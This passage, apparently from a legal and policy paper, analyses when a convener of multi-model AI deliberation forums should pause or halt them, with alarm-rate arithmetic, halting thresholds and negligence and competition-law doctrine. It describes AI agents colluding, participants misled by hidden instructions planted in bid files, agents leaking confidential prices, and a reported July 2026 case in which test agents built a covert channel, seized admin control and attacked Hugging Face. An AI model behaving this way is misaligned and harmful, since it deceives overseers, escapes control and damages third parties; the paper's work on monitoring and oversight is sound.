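| Ask for reasons | A participant switches bids without explaining why | The stated reason may not be why it switched |
| Repeat the blind poll | Several participants switch in one round and nobody has raised a new fact | Fresh copies have the same trained blind spots |
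| Isolate a participant | One participant makes a false claim or seems to follow a hidden instruction | The others may already have adopted its claim |
| Discard a round | The claim has reached the others | An earlier round may have the same problem |
| Pause | The city can't explain an alarm before the next round is due | The cause is still there when the forum resumes |
| Halt | The odds of compromise pass the threshold derived below | The city still has to choose a bid |
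| Notify those who rely on the result | The panel already has a result that the city now doubts | Officials may have acted on it |

The city doesn't have to work down the table in order. A forum stops between rounds anyway, so the city can pause at the first alarm and do the smaller checks during the pause. If the panel is about to sign a contract, the city should warn it immediately. The warning should describe what the city doubts, without claiming that anybody rigged the forum.

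The city can discard a round only if it has a saved record to return to. Reid and colleagues recommend checkpoints for long tasks, so that operators can return agents to the last known good state. In a forum, the checkpoint is the transcript at the end of the previous round. The city should give that transcript to fresh copies of the participants, because the old copies still have the discarded messages in their input.

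A halt also has to stop everything the forum started. Reid and colleagues warn that when an agent stops, the agents it launched may keep running. If a participant has sent a search agent to look for a lamp recall, the city has to stop that agent too.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose one forum in 100 is compromised and the monitor's false-alarm rate is 1%. In Mohsin and Rahman's staged committees, the best transcript monitor had a recall of 25% at that rate, and the best activation probe had 86%. Of 10,000 forums, 100 would be compromised and 9,900 sound. The transcript monitor would raise 25 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about 20% of its alarms would be correct. The probe would raise 86 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about 46% of its alarms would be correct.

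The result depends heavily on how common compromised forums are, which nobody knows.

| Forums that are compromised | Alarm is right, 25% recall | Alarm is right, 86% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 46% |
| 1 in 10 | 74% | 91% |

It also depends on the false-alarm rate staying at 1%. If the rate rose to 4%, as it once did when Mohsin and Rahman reused a threshold on another task, and one forum in 100 were compromised, only about 6% of the transcript monitor's alarms would be correct.

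If the transcript monitor raises no alarm, the chance that the forum is compromised falls only from 1% to about 0.8%. The city therefore can't treat the lack of an alarm as evidence that the discussion was sound.

To combine an alarm with other evidence, it is easier to work with odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here the odds before the alarm are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 25 gives about 1 to 4, or a probability of about 20%. Now suppose the city repeats the blind poll, which would look suspicious in 30% of compromised sessions and 10% of sound ones. A suspicious poll triples the odds to about 3 to 4, which raises the probability to about 43%.

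That multiplication is valid only if the poll and the monitor make their mistakes independently. Two language models that read the same transcript may misread it in the same way, so a second alarm from another text monitor would add less than evidence of a different kind. For example, if an official finds a hidden instruction in bid B's file for any AI reader to prefer that bid, the odds rise enormously, because sound forums almost never contain such an instruction.

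### When a halt pays

Let p be the probability that the session is compromised, C the cost of halting a sound session, and L the loss that a halt avoids in a compromised one, after deducting the cost of the halt itself. Halting gains L with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p. It pays on average when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Dividing both sides by L and by 1 − p gives the rule:

p ÷ (1 − p) > C ÷ L

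A halt is therefore worthwhile when the odds of compromise exceed the harm from a needless halt divided by the loss avoided. When an alarm has a 20% chance of being right, the odds are 1 to 4, so the avoided loss must be at least about four times the harm from a needless halt. At 46%, it need only be about 1.2 times that harm.

For the lighting contract, suppose as before that a needless halt costs €10,000 in delay and repeated work, and a wrong award costs €200,000. About 41% of the collusion attempts in Mohsin and Rahman's main comparison succeeded, so the city might cautiously assume that 45% of compromised sessions lead to a wrong award. A compromised session then costs €90,000 on average, and halting it saves €80,000 after deducting the €10,000 for the halt. C ÷ L is one-eighth, so halting saves money on average once the probability of compromise passes 11%. If the city could only halt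 or carry on, it should halt whenever the transcript monitor raises an alarm.

But the convener can also pause the session and check it. Suppose a check costs €500 and wrongly flags 10% of sound sessions as compromised. A good check detects 80% of compromised sessions and a weak one 50%. The table applies each response to the 124 alarms from the transcript monitor. The last column averages the avoidable losses, needless halts and checking costs.

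| Response | Compromised sessions that continue | Sound sessions halted | Average cost per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | 25 | 0 | €16,100 |
| Halt at every alarm | 0 | 99 | €8,000 |
| Pause for a good check | 5 | 10 | €4,500 |
| Pause for a weak check | 12 or 13 | 10 | €9,400 |

Pausing for a weak check is worse than halting immediately. Even when the weak check finds nothing, the odds of compromise are about 1 to 7, above the threshold of 1 to 8. The city should halt no matter what the check finds, so the check is a waste of money. A pause is useful only if the city can find out what went wrong.

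The harm done by a needless halt depends largely on what replaces the forum. The city can ask its officials to compare the bids themselves, as they would have done without AI. A hospital that needs a drug dose within minutes may have no good substitute, so it needs to arrange one before it opens the forum.

A convener without reliable figures can use the rule in reverse. Officials may not know whether an alarm has a 15% or a 25% chance of being right, but they can usually judge whether a wrong award would cost well over four times as much as starting again.

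### What makes a forum visibly compromised

The halting rule suggests defining a forum as visibly compromised when two conditions hold. First, some sign in that session makes compromise more likely than in an average forum. Second, the odds of compromise exceed the loss from a needless halt divided by the loss that halting a compromised forum would avoid. The convener should judge the odds from what it knows at the time and what it would have learned from checks it ought to have made.

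Without the requirement of a sign in that session, the ordinary risk alone could justify halting every forum before anyone spoke. At a risk of one in 100, this would happen if the avoided loss were 200 times the loss from a needless halt. A convener in that position has a reason not to rely on forums at all, or to have people check every result, but it hasn't seen anything wrong with this particular discussion.

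"What the convener knows" has to include what its staff and monitors have recorded. Otherwise an organisation could avoid the duty to act by keeping its security team's findings from its managers. Collusion does not count as visible if no reasonable check would have revealed it, even if it looks obvious after an investigation. A halt can also be correct even if the session later proves sound.

One objection is that the threshold can be far below 50%. In the lighting example, a forum with a 20% chance of being compromised would count as "visibly compromised", although it is probably sound. But the term means only that the convener has enough evidence to act. When the city halts, it should report "an alarm we could not resolve" and not accuse a bidder or a developer until it has much stronger evidence. The next section covers whether failing to act at this point is a legal wrong.

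### Whether people can act in time

A rule for halting achieves little if the person in charge isn't paying attention. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that laws requiring human oversight assume abilities that people lack. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Although the robot had malfunctioned earlier, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit and ignored a clearly marked safe route.

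Attention also fades when people watch a system that usually works. Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they were too detached from what was happening to recover. He concludes that a regulator that requires people to do what they cannot reliably do is in effect requiring them to fail.

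The people in these examples had seconds or minutes to react, whereas a forum can wait between rounds until an official releases the next one. Waiting gives the official more time, but an official who is too trusting might still release every round without reading it.

Htin would counter excessive trust by making the overseer do some of the work. A judge, for example, would enter her reasoning before seeing a computer's risk score, and the system would prompt her to reconcile the two if they differed. Before seeing the monitor's score, the city's official could similarly write down whether each switch of vote had a good reason. Htin would also require organisations to train people on both failures and normal operation.

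That training matters a great deal for a small agency. With 50 forums a year and the figures above, the transcript monitor would raise an alarm about every 19 months and a correct one about every eight years. An official could handle only a few real cases in a whole career. The agency can give officials practice with planted cases, as described earlier. For cases drawn from past work, Reid and colleagues recommend comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what a review with enough time and resources finds. The difference indicates which failures the normal process misses.

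A large convener has the opposite problem. With 1,000 forums a week, the same monitor would raise about 12 alarms, which one official could investigate in about 25 hours at two hours each. If the false-alarm rate rose to 4%, the monitor would raise about 42 alarms, which would take 84 hours. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When the queue exceeds it, the organisation should slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. An official asked to clear all 42 alarms in a week would probably approve some without thinking about them.

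### Halting only the unwelcome results

A convener can misuse the power to halt. Suppose two bids, A and B, are equally good, and a sound forum recommends each half the time. An official who prefers A accepts every result for A but looks for a reason to halt and start again whenever B wins. A then wins 75% of the time if the official can rerun the forum once, and 88% of the time with two reruns. Each halt may look justified, because almost any transcript contains an unexplained switch of position or a doubtful claim.

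The best protection is a stopping rule that the city writes before the forum opens. It should list the signals that trigger each response, name the person who decides, limit the number of reruns and require the city to report every result, including discarded ones. An official can also judge an alarm without knowing which bid benefits, if someone first replaces the bidders' names and other identifying details in the evidence. After a few years, the city can compare how often it halted forums that favoured its existing suppliers with how often it halted others.

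A strange result can be a fair reason to investigate. If the forum recommends a bid that fails a compulsory safety requirement, something has gone wrong, regardless of which bid the official prefers. The city should write that trigger into the rule beforehand, so that officials don't call a result strange merely because they wanted another bid to win.

The rule also has to allow for repeated checks. A monitor that runs after each of four rounds, with a 1% false-alarm rate per check, could flag almost 4% of sound forums. Researchers who check clinical trial data several times face a similar problem, and they commonly set stricter thresholds for the early checks. The city can do the same, and it should measure recall and false alarms for the whole session before using the base-rate calculation.

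One difficulty with fixed rules is deciding whether to keep them secret. Reid and colleagues advise hiding the triggers of automatic limits from participants so that agents don't game them, and Mohsin and Rahman's probe caught less when colluders knew about it and tried to evade it. But a rule that no outsider can see offers little protection against a biased convener. The city could keep the exact thresholds out of the participants' prompts, deposit them with an auditor before the forum, and publish them afterwards.

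Nobody can list every failure in advance, so the city should let officials stop a forum for an unlisted reason if they record the reason and a second person promptly agrees. It should be stricter about decisions to ignore a listed trigger, since a convener under pressure to finish will tend to ignore triggers that warrant stopping.

### Trading halts and drug trials

Financial markets have long had rules for halting trading before anyone knows what went wrong or who is to blame. Under the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, a regulated market must be able to halt or limit trading temporarily if prices move significantly in a short period. The Market Abuse Regulation separately requires trading venues to have systems for detecting manipulation and to report suspicious orders and transactions to the authorities without delay.

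Reid and colleagues propose similar "circuit breakers" for large groups of agents, with responses that range from slowing activity to pausing the whole system. The proposal is meant for shared environments, such as markets where many buying agents switch supplier at once. They admit that choosing the thresholds is difficult.

For a single forum, the useful idea is to decide whether to pause separately from deciding who is to blame. The comparison with trading halts is weaker in other respects. Unlike a market, a forum has no prices that everyone can measure, only votes and arguments, and a sudden swing to bid B may mean that a participant noticed the missing replacement lamps. Traders can also use a halt to think again or find new information. Language models do not calm down during a pause, so pausing a forum helps only if people use the time to investigate or change something.

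American drug-trial rules come closer to a duty to supervise. Under 21 CFR 312.56, the sponsor of a trial must monitor its progress and review safety evidence as it arrives. If an investigator breaks the rules, the sponsor must promptly bring them into compliance or end their participation, much as a convener might isolate a participant. If the sponsor finds that the drug presents an "unreasonable and significant risk" to the people taking it, the sponsor must stop the trials that present the risk and notify the regulator, the ethics boards and the investigators. The trials must stop as soon as possible, and no later than five working days after the sponsor decides that they should.

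The deadline starts when the sponsor makes its decision, so the sponsor can postpone the deadline by postponing the decision. Only the separate duty to keep reviewing the evidence makes such a delay hard to justify. A convener likewise needs both a deadline for acting on its decision and a duty to keep reviewing the evidence. Otherwise, it could promise to halt "once we conclude that the forum is compromised" and avoid halting by never reaching a conclusion.

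The reasons for the drug rule only partly apply to forums. Trials can injure or kill people, while the city's forum mainly puts money at risk. But stopping a trial can also deprive patients of a useful treatment and destroy years of evidence, which justifies requiring a serious risk first. The city can repeat its forum in a few days, so it should pause on much weaker evidence. Neither regime covers a forum as such, because both apply to named kinds of organisation. They support an argument about what careful supervisors do, but they don't impose a duty on the city.

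### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, so this was not a forum. But the agents found a private channel and coordinated through it, alarms went off, and people had to decide whether to stop the tests.

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of those were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

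| Date in 2026 | What someone could see | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents left one another messages in a shared software store. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent doing this, and some forbidden internet access | Agents were still using the channel in late June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
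| 4–5 July | The software store failed, and responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' access and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | Leaders of incident response did not yet appreciate the significance of the agents' messages | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new channel, reached the internet and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | The tests continued |
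| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests, found the link and informed Hugging Face |
| 25 July | The investigation was continuing | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage |

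Hugging Face discovered and announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked for some stolen credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that more than 50 agents joined the new channel and sent over 1,000 messages within a few hours of the first one. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Nobody could have supervised this by reading the messages as they arrived. But the agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task, so an automated monitor that read this reasoning could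 have flagged the attack.

OpenAI says its current monitor of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and such tests usually overstate how well a monitor works.

The alarm on 27 June was real. Responders had correctly identified the test and the improvised channel, but the on-call staff still advised against stopping. Under the halting rule, the odds that something was wrong were already high, so the mistake was probably underestimating the possible loss. OpenAI seems to have been able to tolerate a pause, since it interrupted its cyber tests for about two days in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier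 response.

Hindsight can make us too hard on the staff. They did not know about Hugging Face, and the agents that attacked it were in tests that began on 8 July. Stopping one test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack unless OpenAI had also investigated the channel and closed it. The decision to resume on 7 July looks harder to defend. By then, responders knew that somebody had taken control of an important system, and OpenAI had blocked the known weaknesses without fully understanding how the agents were working together. If we combine what OpenAI's different teams knew, the tests were visibly compromised, as defined above, by 5 July at the latest.

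Outsiders can't fully check this judgement. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at those dates. The account of why staff let the tests continue in June therefore comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they noted.

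OpenAI now sends its most severe alerts to staff at any hour and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. That makes sense for a pause, which usually causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. The rule would be too strict for a final halt, because most alarms about rare events are false and few can be disproved in half an hour.

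The city could easily adopt the same default by keeping the next round closed until somebody has explained the alarm. It should also decide who may reopen the forum, as OpenAI plans to do for restarts after an incident. The city could require that person to write down what caused the alarm and what has changed since. If they can explain neither, the forum should stay closed and the officials should compare the bids themselves.

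## Whether failing to halt is a wrong separate from choosing the models

A convener that chose its models carefully can still be negligent if it later ignores a sign that the forum has gone wrong. Courts already treat negligent hiring and negligent supervision as separate faults by an employer. No court appears to have decided whether the same distinction applies to an AI forum, but under general law, failing to act on a warning sign can be a separate breach of duty, although the city can recover the same loss only once.

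### An ignored alarm

Suppose the city hires a consultancy to run the lighting forum. The consultancy tests a range of models on old tenders, picks five that seldom make the same mistakes, and promises in its contract to monitor the discussion. After round 2, the monitor raises an alarm. The analyst on duty assumes it is false and opens round 3 without checking. The forum recommends bid B by five votes to nil, the consultancy passes on the result without mentioning the alarm, and the city signs a contract with the bidder. The city later discovers that a hidden line in bid B's file, which a careful intake check had missed, led participant 3 to mislead the others. The wrong award costs the city €200,000.

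The AI Act's duty to suspend use does not cover procurement, so the city has to rely on contract and negligence. The consultancy owed the city a duty of care because it gave a recommendation it knew the city would rely on. The city doesn't need to establish that the consultancy had a further duty to rescue the city from a bad forum, because the consultancy was running the forum, and running it carefully included stopping when something looked wrong.

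Abraham and Kendrick (2019), in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, defend a general version of this view. They argue that duties to act, including those that follow from earlier risky conduct, involve conventional negligence, though lawyers often treat them as exceptions to the rule that nobody has to help a stranger. If Abraham and Kendrick are right, the city's claim needs no special doctrine, but ignoring the alarm then looks more like a second careless act within one activity than a separate kind of wrong.

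With the figures used earlier, only about one in five alarms from a transcript monitor is correct, but pausing for a good check leads to a much smaller loss on average than ignoring the alarm. The analyst should therefore have paused and investigated, and the breach may have been her failure to do that rather than her failure to halt. If she had investigated competently and found nothing, the consultancy would probably not have been negligent in continuing, even though the forum was in fact compromised.

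The city must also show that the consultancy knew, or should have known, enough to act. This is easy here because the analyst saw the alarm, and courts normally treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to their employer.

### What a halt would have prevented

Carelessness alone does not entitle the city to damages. In most civil cases it must show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the loss. Here, the check had to find the problem, and the officials then had to choose bid A when they compared the bids themselves. If a good check finds 80% of compromised sessions, as assumed earlier, and the officials would have chosen A 70% of the time, the chance that proper care would have prevented the loss is:

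0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56

The city narrowly succeeds. If the officials would have chosen A only half the time, the figure would be 40% and the claim would fail, however careless the analyst was.

Evidence about the particular forum, where it exists, should replace these averages. If the consultancy's checklist included a search of both files for hidden text, the analyst would almost certainly have found the line. If the officials recorded provisional views before reading the forum's arguments, and most preferred A, the city has good evidence of what they would have done after a halt.

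The city then has to separate the loss that a halt would have prevented from its other losses. Suppose the hidden line also made participant 3 put bidder A's confidential prices into a web search during round 1, and the city had to pay bidder A €15,000 in compensation.

| Item | Amount | Effect on the claim for ignoring the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of bid B | €200,000 | Include it, because a halt would probably have avoided it |
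| Compensation for the leaked prices | €15,000 | Leave it out, because the leak came before the alarm |
| Delay and repeated work after a halt | €10,000 | Subtract it, because the city would have had to bear it |

The claim is therefore worth €190,000. To recover the €15,000 as well, the city would need to prove an earlier fault, such as choosing a model that the consultancy knew was easily misled or giving participants a search tool they did not need.

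In an advisory forum, a halt at the first warning can still prevent almost all the harm, because it withholds the result and nothing happens until the city signs. Causation is therefore easier to prove than in many supervision cases, where the injury and the first warning come close together. It is harder to prove if participants can send payments or change records during the discussion.

Suppose the alarm was false. Nobody tampered with the forum, and bid B turned out badly only because the bidder went bankrupt. A halt might still have led the officials to A by luck. But in *Iverson v. NPC International, Inc* (2011), an employment case, the South Dakota Supreme Court repeated the rule that harm must fall "within the class of reasonably foreseeable hazards that the duty exists to prevent". The consultancy had to respond to the alarm because of the risk of manipulation, and an unrelated bankruptcy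 is a different hazard. The city would therefore have to prove both that an alarm sounded and that the forum was compromised.

### Careless selection and no warning sign

In the reverse case, the consultancy picks five versions of one developer's model without testing them together. All five overlook the same flaw in bid B's guarantee and vote for B from the start. The monitor raises no alert, and an analyst reads every message without finding anything odd. The city again loses €200,000.

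| | Good selection, ignored alarm | Careless selection, no warning |
|---|---|---|
| When the fault occurred | After round 2 | Before the forum opened |
| What the consultancy should have known | Something might be wrong with this session | Models from one developer can share mistakes |
| What proper care would have changed | Somebody would have paused and checked | The panel would have included other models |
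| What the city may struggle to prove | The officials would have chosen A | Other models would have noticed the flaw |

The failure to halt is not a wrong in this second case, because the consultancy had no reason to halt. The city has to rely on its claim about the choice of models, which could be harder to win than it looks. The city can probably show that the careless choice caused its loss if carefully chosen panels spot this type of flaw in 65% of old tenders, but probably not if they spot it in only 35%. The earlier evidence that models from different developers often make the same mistakes would help the consultancy.

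*Iverson* shows how courts separate these stages when the participants are people. Pizza Hut hired Norman Williams to prepare food and wash dishes, although he had told the manager he was on parole for a violent felony. The manager did not look further, so he never learned of an earlier carjacking conviction. After about seven months without incident, Williams broke a former colleague's jaw at the restaurant. The former colleague sued Pizza Hut for negligent hiring, failure to control Williams, negligent supervision and the assault.

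He lost every claim, but for different reasons. On hiring, the judges considered only the job Pizza Hut first hired Williams for, which involved little contact with the public, and ignored the wider responsibilities it gave him later. On control, they asked what Pizza Hut should have foreseen at the time of the attack, and found no sign of danger apart from the conviction. They also described negligent supervision as a separate claim that depends on whether the employer managed its staff with ordinary care.

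The hiring duty applies when the models are chosen. If the consultancy carefully picked models for lighting tenders, that choice doesn't become careless when the city later uses them to judge bridge repairs. But it might be careless to leave them in place for the new job without further tests.

A claim for careless selection can also stand alone. In *Alonzo v. Menholt*, as reported by FindLaw, a couple sued a Minnesota farm after a crash, claiming that it had been negligent in selecting another farm as its contractor. The trial court accepted that the state's law allowed such a claim. The case did not depend on anyone having watched the contractor at work. A convener usually has more control over its forum than a customer has over a contractor, so a claim about supervision suits a forum better than it suited that farm.

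### What the two Restatement rules add

Section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency is the American rule that lists these faults most directly. It makes a principal (someone who acts through an agent) liable if its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent harms somebody else. A claimant needs to prove negligence in only one of these tasks. Open Casebook, a site with materials for law students, lists this negligence alongside other grounds for a principal's liability, such as giving an agent apparent authority that the agent then uses to commit a wrong.

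The section does not apply directly to models because, as Kolt notes, they cannot be agents in American law. Section 1.01, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), also requires an agent to consent to act on another's behalf and under their control. A court could apply the list of faults to models by analogy, and Zuroff's proposal would make that extension explicit, but neither is settled law.

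The analyst, however, is a person. Section 7.07 makes her employer liable for wrongs she commits while doing her job, so the consultancy would be liable if she owed the city a duty herself and negligently ignored the alarm. Section 7.05 could also apply if the consultancy put an untrained person in charge of the monitor. The city can therefore base a claim for the human failure on established agency law, without asking a court to treat participant 3 as an employee.

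Section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts covers a situation in which the convener did nothing wrong at first. Someone whose earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm of a type characteristic of that conduct must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm, even if the conduct was not careless. Nora Freeman Engstrom's review for Jotwell gives the example of Mel, who lends his neighbour a car that he reasonably thinks is safe. That evening his wife tells him that the brakes felt weak, but he says nothing, and the next day the neighbour crashes. Mel should have passed on the warning, even though he was not at fault for lending the car.

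Suppose a hospital carefully chooses and supervises the models in a medical forum, and a patient goes home with the dose they recommend. The next morning, the hospital discovers that a document the models read contained a hidden instruction to recommend too high a dose. Under section 39, the hospital would have to take reasonable steps to warn the patient, even if nobody could have caught the instruction earlier. Failing to do so would be the clearest example of a later wrong that does not depend on any fault in choosing the models or running the discussion.

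The section would not help the city recover €200,000, because it covers only physical harm. It also does not make the convener responsible for every accident that follows from the forum. In another of Engstrom's examples, a man takes a friend to a basketball game, and the friend, distracted by his team's defeat, falls down the stairs. The man has no duty under the section to help his friend, because taking someone to a game does not create a characteristic risk of falling. Where the rule applies, a claimant must still show that the response was unreasonable.

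Courts also use the rule less than its formal status suggests. Engstrom reports that 32 American jurisdictions have adopted it, but that only Texas and West Virginia have ten or more cases that relied on it. Because Restatements are not statutes, courts can also decline to follow them, as Arizona's supreme court has done with the torts volume's general approach to duty. A claimant would be unwise to rely only on section 39 if ordinary negligence would support the claim.

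### A convener that prefers not to know

Liability for ignoring an alarm depends on what the convener knew or should have known. One objection is that this rewards conveners for not monitoring their forums. A consultancy that monitors creates evidence against itself, while a competitor that doesn't can truthfully say it never received a warning.

The usual answer is constructive knowledge, meaning what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have known. The rule on controlling employees in *Iverson* covers employers who "should know" that they need to step in. The South Dakota judges also discussed an earlier case in which a racetrack gave an underage worker unsupervised access to alcohol. He got drunk at work, drove away and seriously injured a motorcycle passenger. The racetrack had a duty to supervise him, even if it had never caught him drinking before, because somebody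 in his position could foreseeably drink too much.

A convener that knows about herding and prompt injection in general may have to look for them before it sees any sign of either. Its duty to investigate can also cover alarms that its staff never opened, since it could have read them at any time.

Constructive knowledge solves only part of the problem, because the city still has to prove causation. If the consultancy carelessly ran the lighting forum without a monitor, the city must show that a reasonable monitor would have raised an alarm, that somebody would have found the cause, and that the officials would then have chosen A. The table uses the recall figures from Mohsin and Rahman's committees, although those monitors looked for collusion rather than hidden instructions.

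| What happened | Chance that proper care would have avoided the loss |
|---|---|
| The monitor raised an alarm and nobody checked | 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% |
| No monitor, but the consultancy should have had a probe with 86% recall | 0.86 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 48% |
| No monitor, but it should have had a text monitor with 25% recall | 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 14% |

On these figures, the city wins against the consultancy that installed a monitor and ignored it but loses against the one that never looked, even though the second may have been more careless. A court could reduce this unfairness by drawing conclusions against a convener that kept no records, or by compensating the city for the lost chance. French courts can award damages in proportion to that chance, which here would be 14% of €190,000, or €26,600. A contract that requires a monitor and sets a fixed payment for leaving it out would be more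 predictable.

Cases about company directors offer another model for dealing with deliberate ignorance. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court said that directors could be liable for a sustained or systematic failure to oversee their company. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors can fail in this way by setting up no reporting system at all, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. The claim in *Stone* failed because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though it had not prevented serious violations.

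In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court let a claim proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker after three people died from eating its products, which were contaminated with listeria. The complaint alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. Managers had received worrying reports, but nothing in the board's minutes suggested that the reports had reached the directors. A consultancy has a similar fault if it sends every alarm to an inbox nobody reads.

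These cases help describe the fault, but the city could not use them directly against the consultancy, because they concern duties that directors owe to their own company. Liability also requires bad faith. The analyst's single mistake would be far from bad faith, while a board that knew staff ignored every alarm and deliberately did nothing would come much closer. The city doesn't need to prove bad faith in an ordinary negligence claim, so the failure of a *Caremark* claim would not mean that the convener had taken reasonable care.

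### Organisers who did not intend collusion

The closest cases on people who organise discussions come from competition law. Suppose a trade association invites five rival lighting suppliers to send their own AI agents to a forum on technical standards. In round 2 the agents begin to exchange planned prices, and the association's monitor raises an alarm.

Besides organising cartel meetings, the consultancy in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2015) supplied the members with sales data, offered to mediate when they disagreed and encouraged compromises. The European Commission fined it €174,000 for each of two infringements.

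According to Steptoe's *AC-Treuhand v Commission*, the court's adviser, Advocate General Wahl, thought that a mere facilitator could not be liable if it was not active on the affected or related markets and the agreement did not restrict its own business. The judges rejected that limit, reasoning that it would leave authorities unable to stop companies in other markets from actively helping a cartel.

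The judgment still requires more than carelessness. The authority must show that the organiser intended to contribute to the participants' common objectives, and that it either knew what the participants were doing or could reasonably have foreseen it and was prepared to take the risk. AC-Treuhand had acted with full knowledge, and its services were meant to help the cartel. The trade association wanted only a discussion of standards, so it would have a good defence if nobody could have expected an exchange of prices.

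The alarm weakens this defence because, if the association reads it and opens round 3 anyway, it can no longer claim that it did not foresee the problem. An authority might also infer that it accepted the risk. The judges noted that attending a cartel meeting without clearly opposing the agreement can be evidence of collusion. The association could still deny that it intended to contribute, but it would be much safer to stop the session, object on the record and report the exchange. EU law allows fines for negligent as well as intentional infringements, but the authority must first prove that the association took part in one.

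*Eturas* (2016), the case about capped travel discounts, is more useful for judging what a message proves. The booking system's administrator emailed at least one agency to ask for a vote on lowering discounts. Two days later it announced a 3% cap through the system's internal mailbox, effective that afternoon. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined the platform's operator and the agencies, except one that had reported the practice.

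In the judgment on the agencies' liability, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, the EU judges held that a court could not infer that an agency ought to have known the message's content merely because the message was sent. Other evidence could support that conclusion, but the agency needed a realistic chance to rebut it. An agency that did know could defend itself by objecting clearly to the administrator, reporting the practice or regularly offering discounts above the cap.

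A convener might cite this ruling to argue that an unread alarm proves nothing. The comparison is weak because the judges relied on the presumption of innocence, which protects companies facing fines, and an ordinary negligence claim does not seek to punish an infringement. The agencies had also received a message from a platform someone else ran, while the consultancy installed the monitor itself and had promised to use it.

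The case against the platform's operator applies to only some conveners. The operator announced the cap and, as the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017) explains, implemented it by technical means. A trade association that wrote a price limit into every agent's prompt would be in a similar position, but not one that failed to notice agents improvising an exchange of prices.

American law went further in the Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982). The society (ASME) published safety codes that its volunteers helped interpret. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets low. One of its vice-presidents, John James, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for such devices. After a rival, Hydrolevel, won an important customer, James and the subcommittee's chairman helped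 draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, complied with the code.

ASME's staff forwarded the letter to the chairman, who had helped write it, and he drafted a reply suggesting that the device was unsafe. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking its accuracy, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. ASME later investigated, failed to discover James's part in the original letter and commended his conduct.

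The court held ASME liable even though ASME had not approved the scheme and did not stand to benefit from it. The men had acted with apparent authority, meaning outsiders could reasonably believe they spoke for ASME. The majority rejected a rule that would have made ASME liable only if it had approved their conduct, because ASME could then avoid liability "by ensuring that it remained ignorant". The majority also thought ASME was best placed to prevent abuse of its reputation.

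This reasoning would apply to a consultancy whose human employee secretly steers a forum towards a favoured supplier and sends out the result in the firm's name. It is harder to apply when a model steers the forum. The Restatement defines apparent authority as a power held by "an agent or other actor", and a claimant might argue that a model is such an actor, but the phrase more likely covers people who merely appear to be agents. *Hydrolevel* is therefore direct authority only on human organisers, though it can support a policy argument about AI participants.

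### Whether a separate fault changes anything

Some lawyers would consider the distinction unnecessary. If the consultancy must already pay for a bad recommendation, proving a second fault would not increase the city's loss. In *Hydrolevel*, the claimant did not need to prove negligent supervision because ASME was liable for what its agents did.

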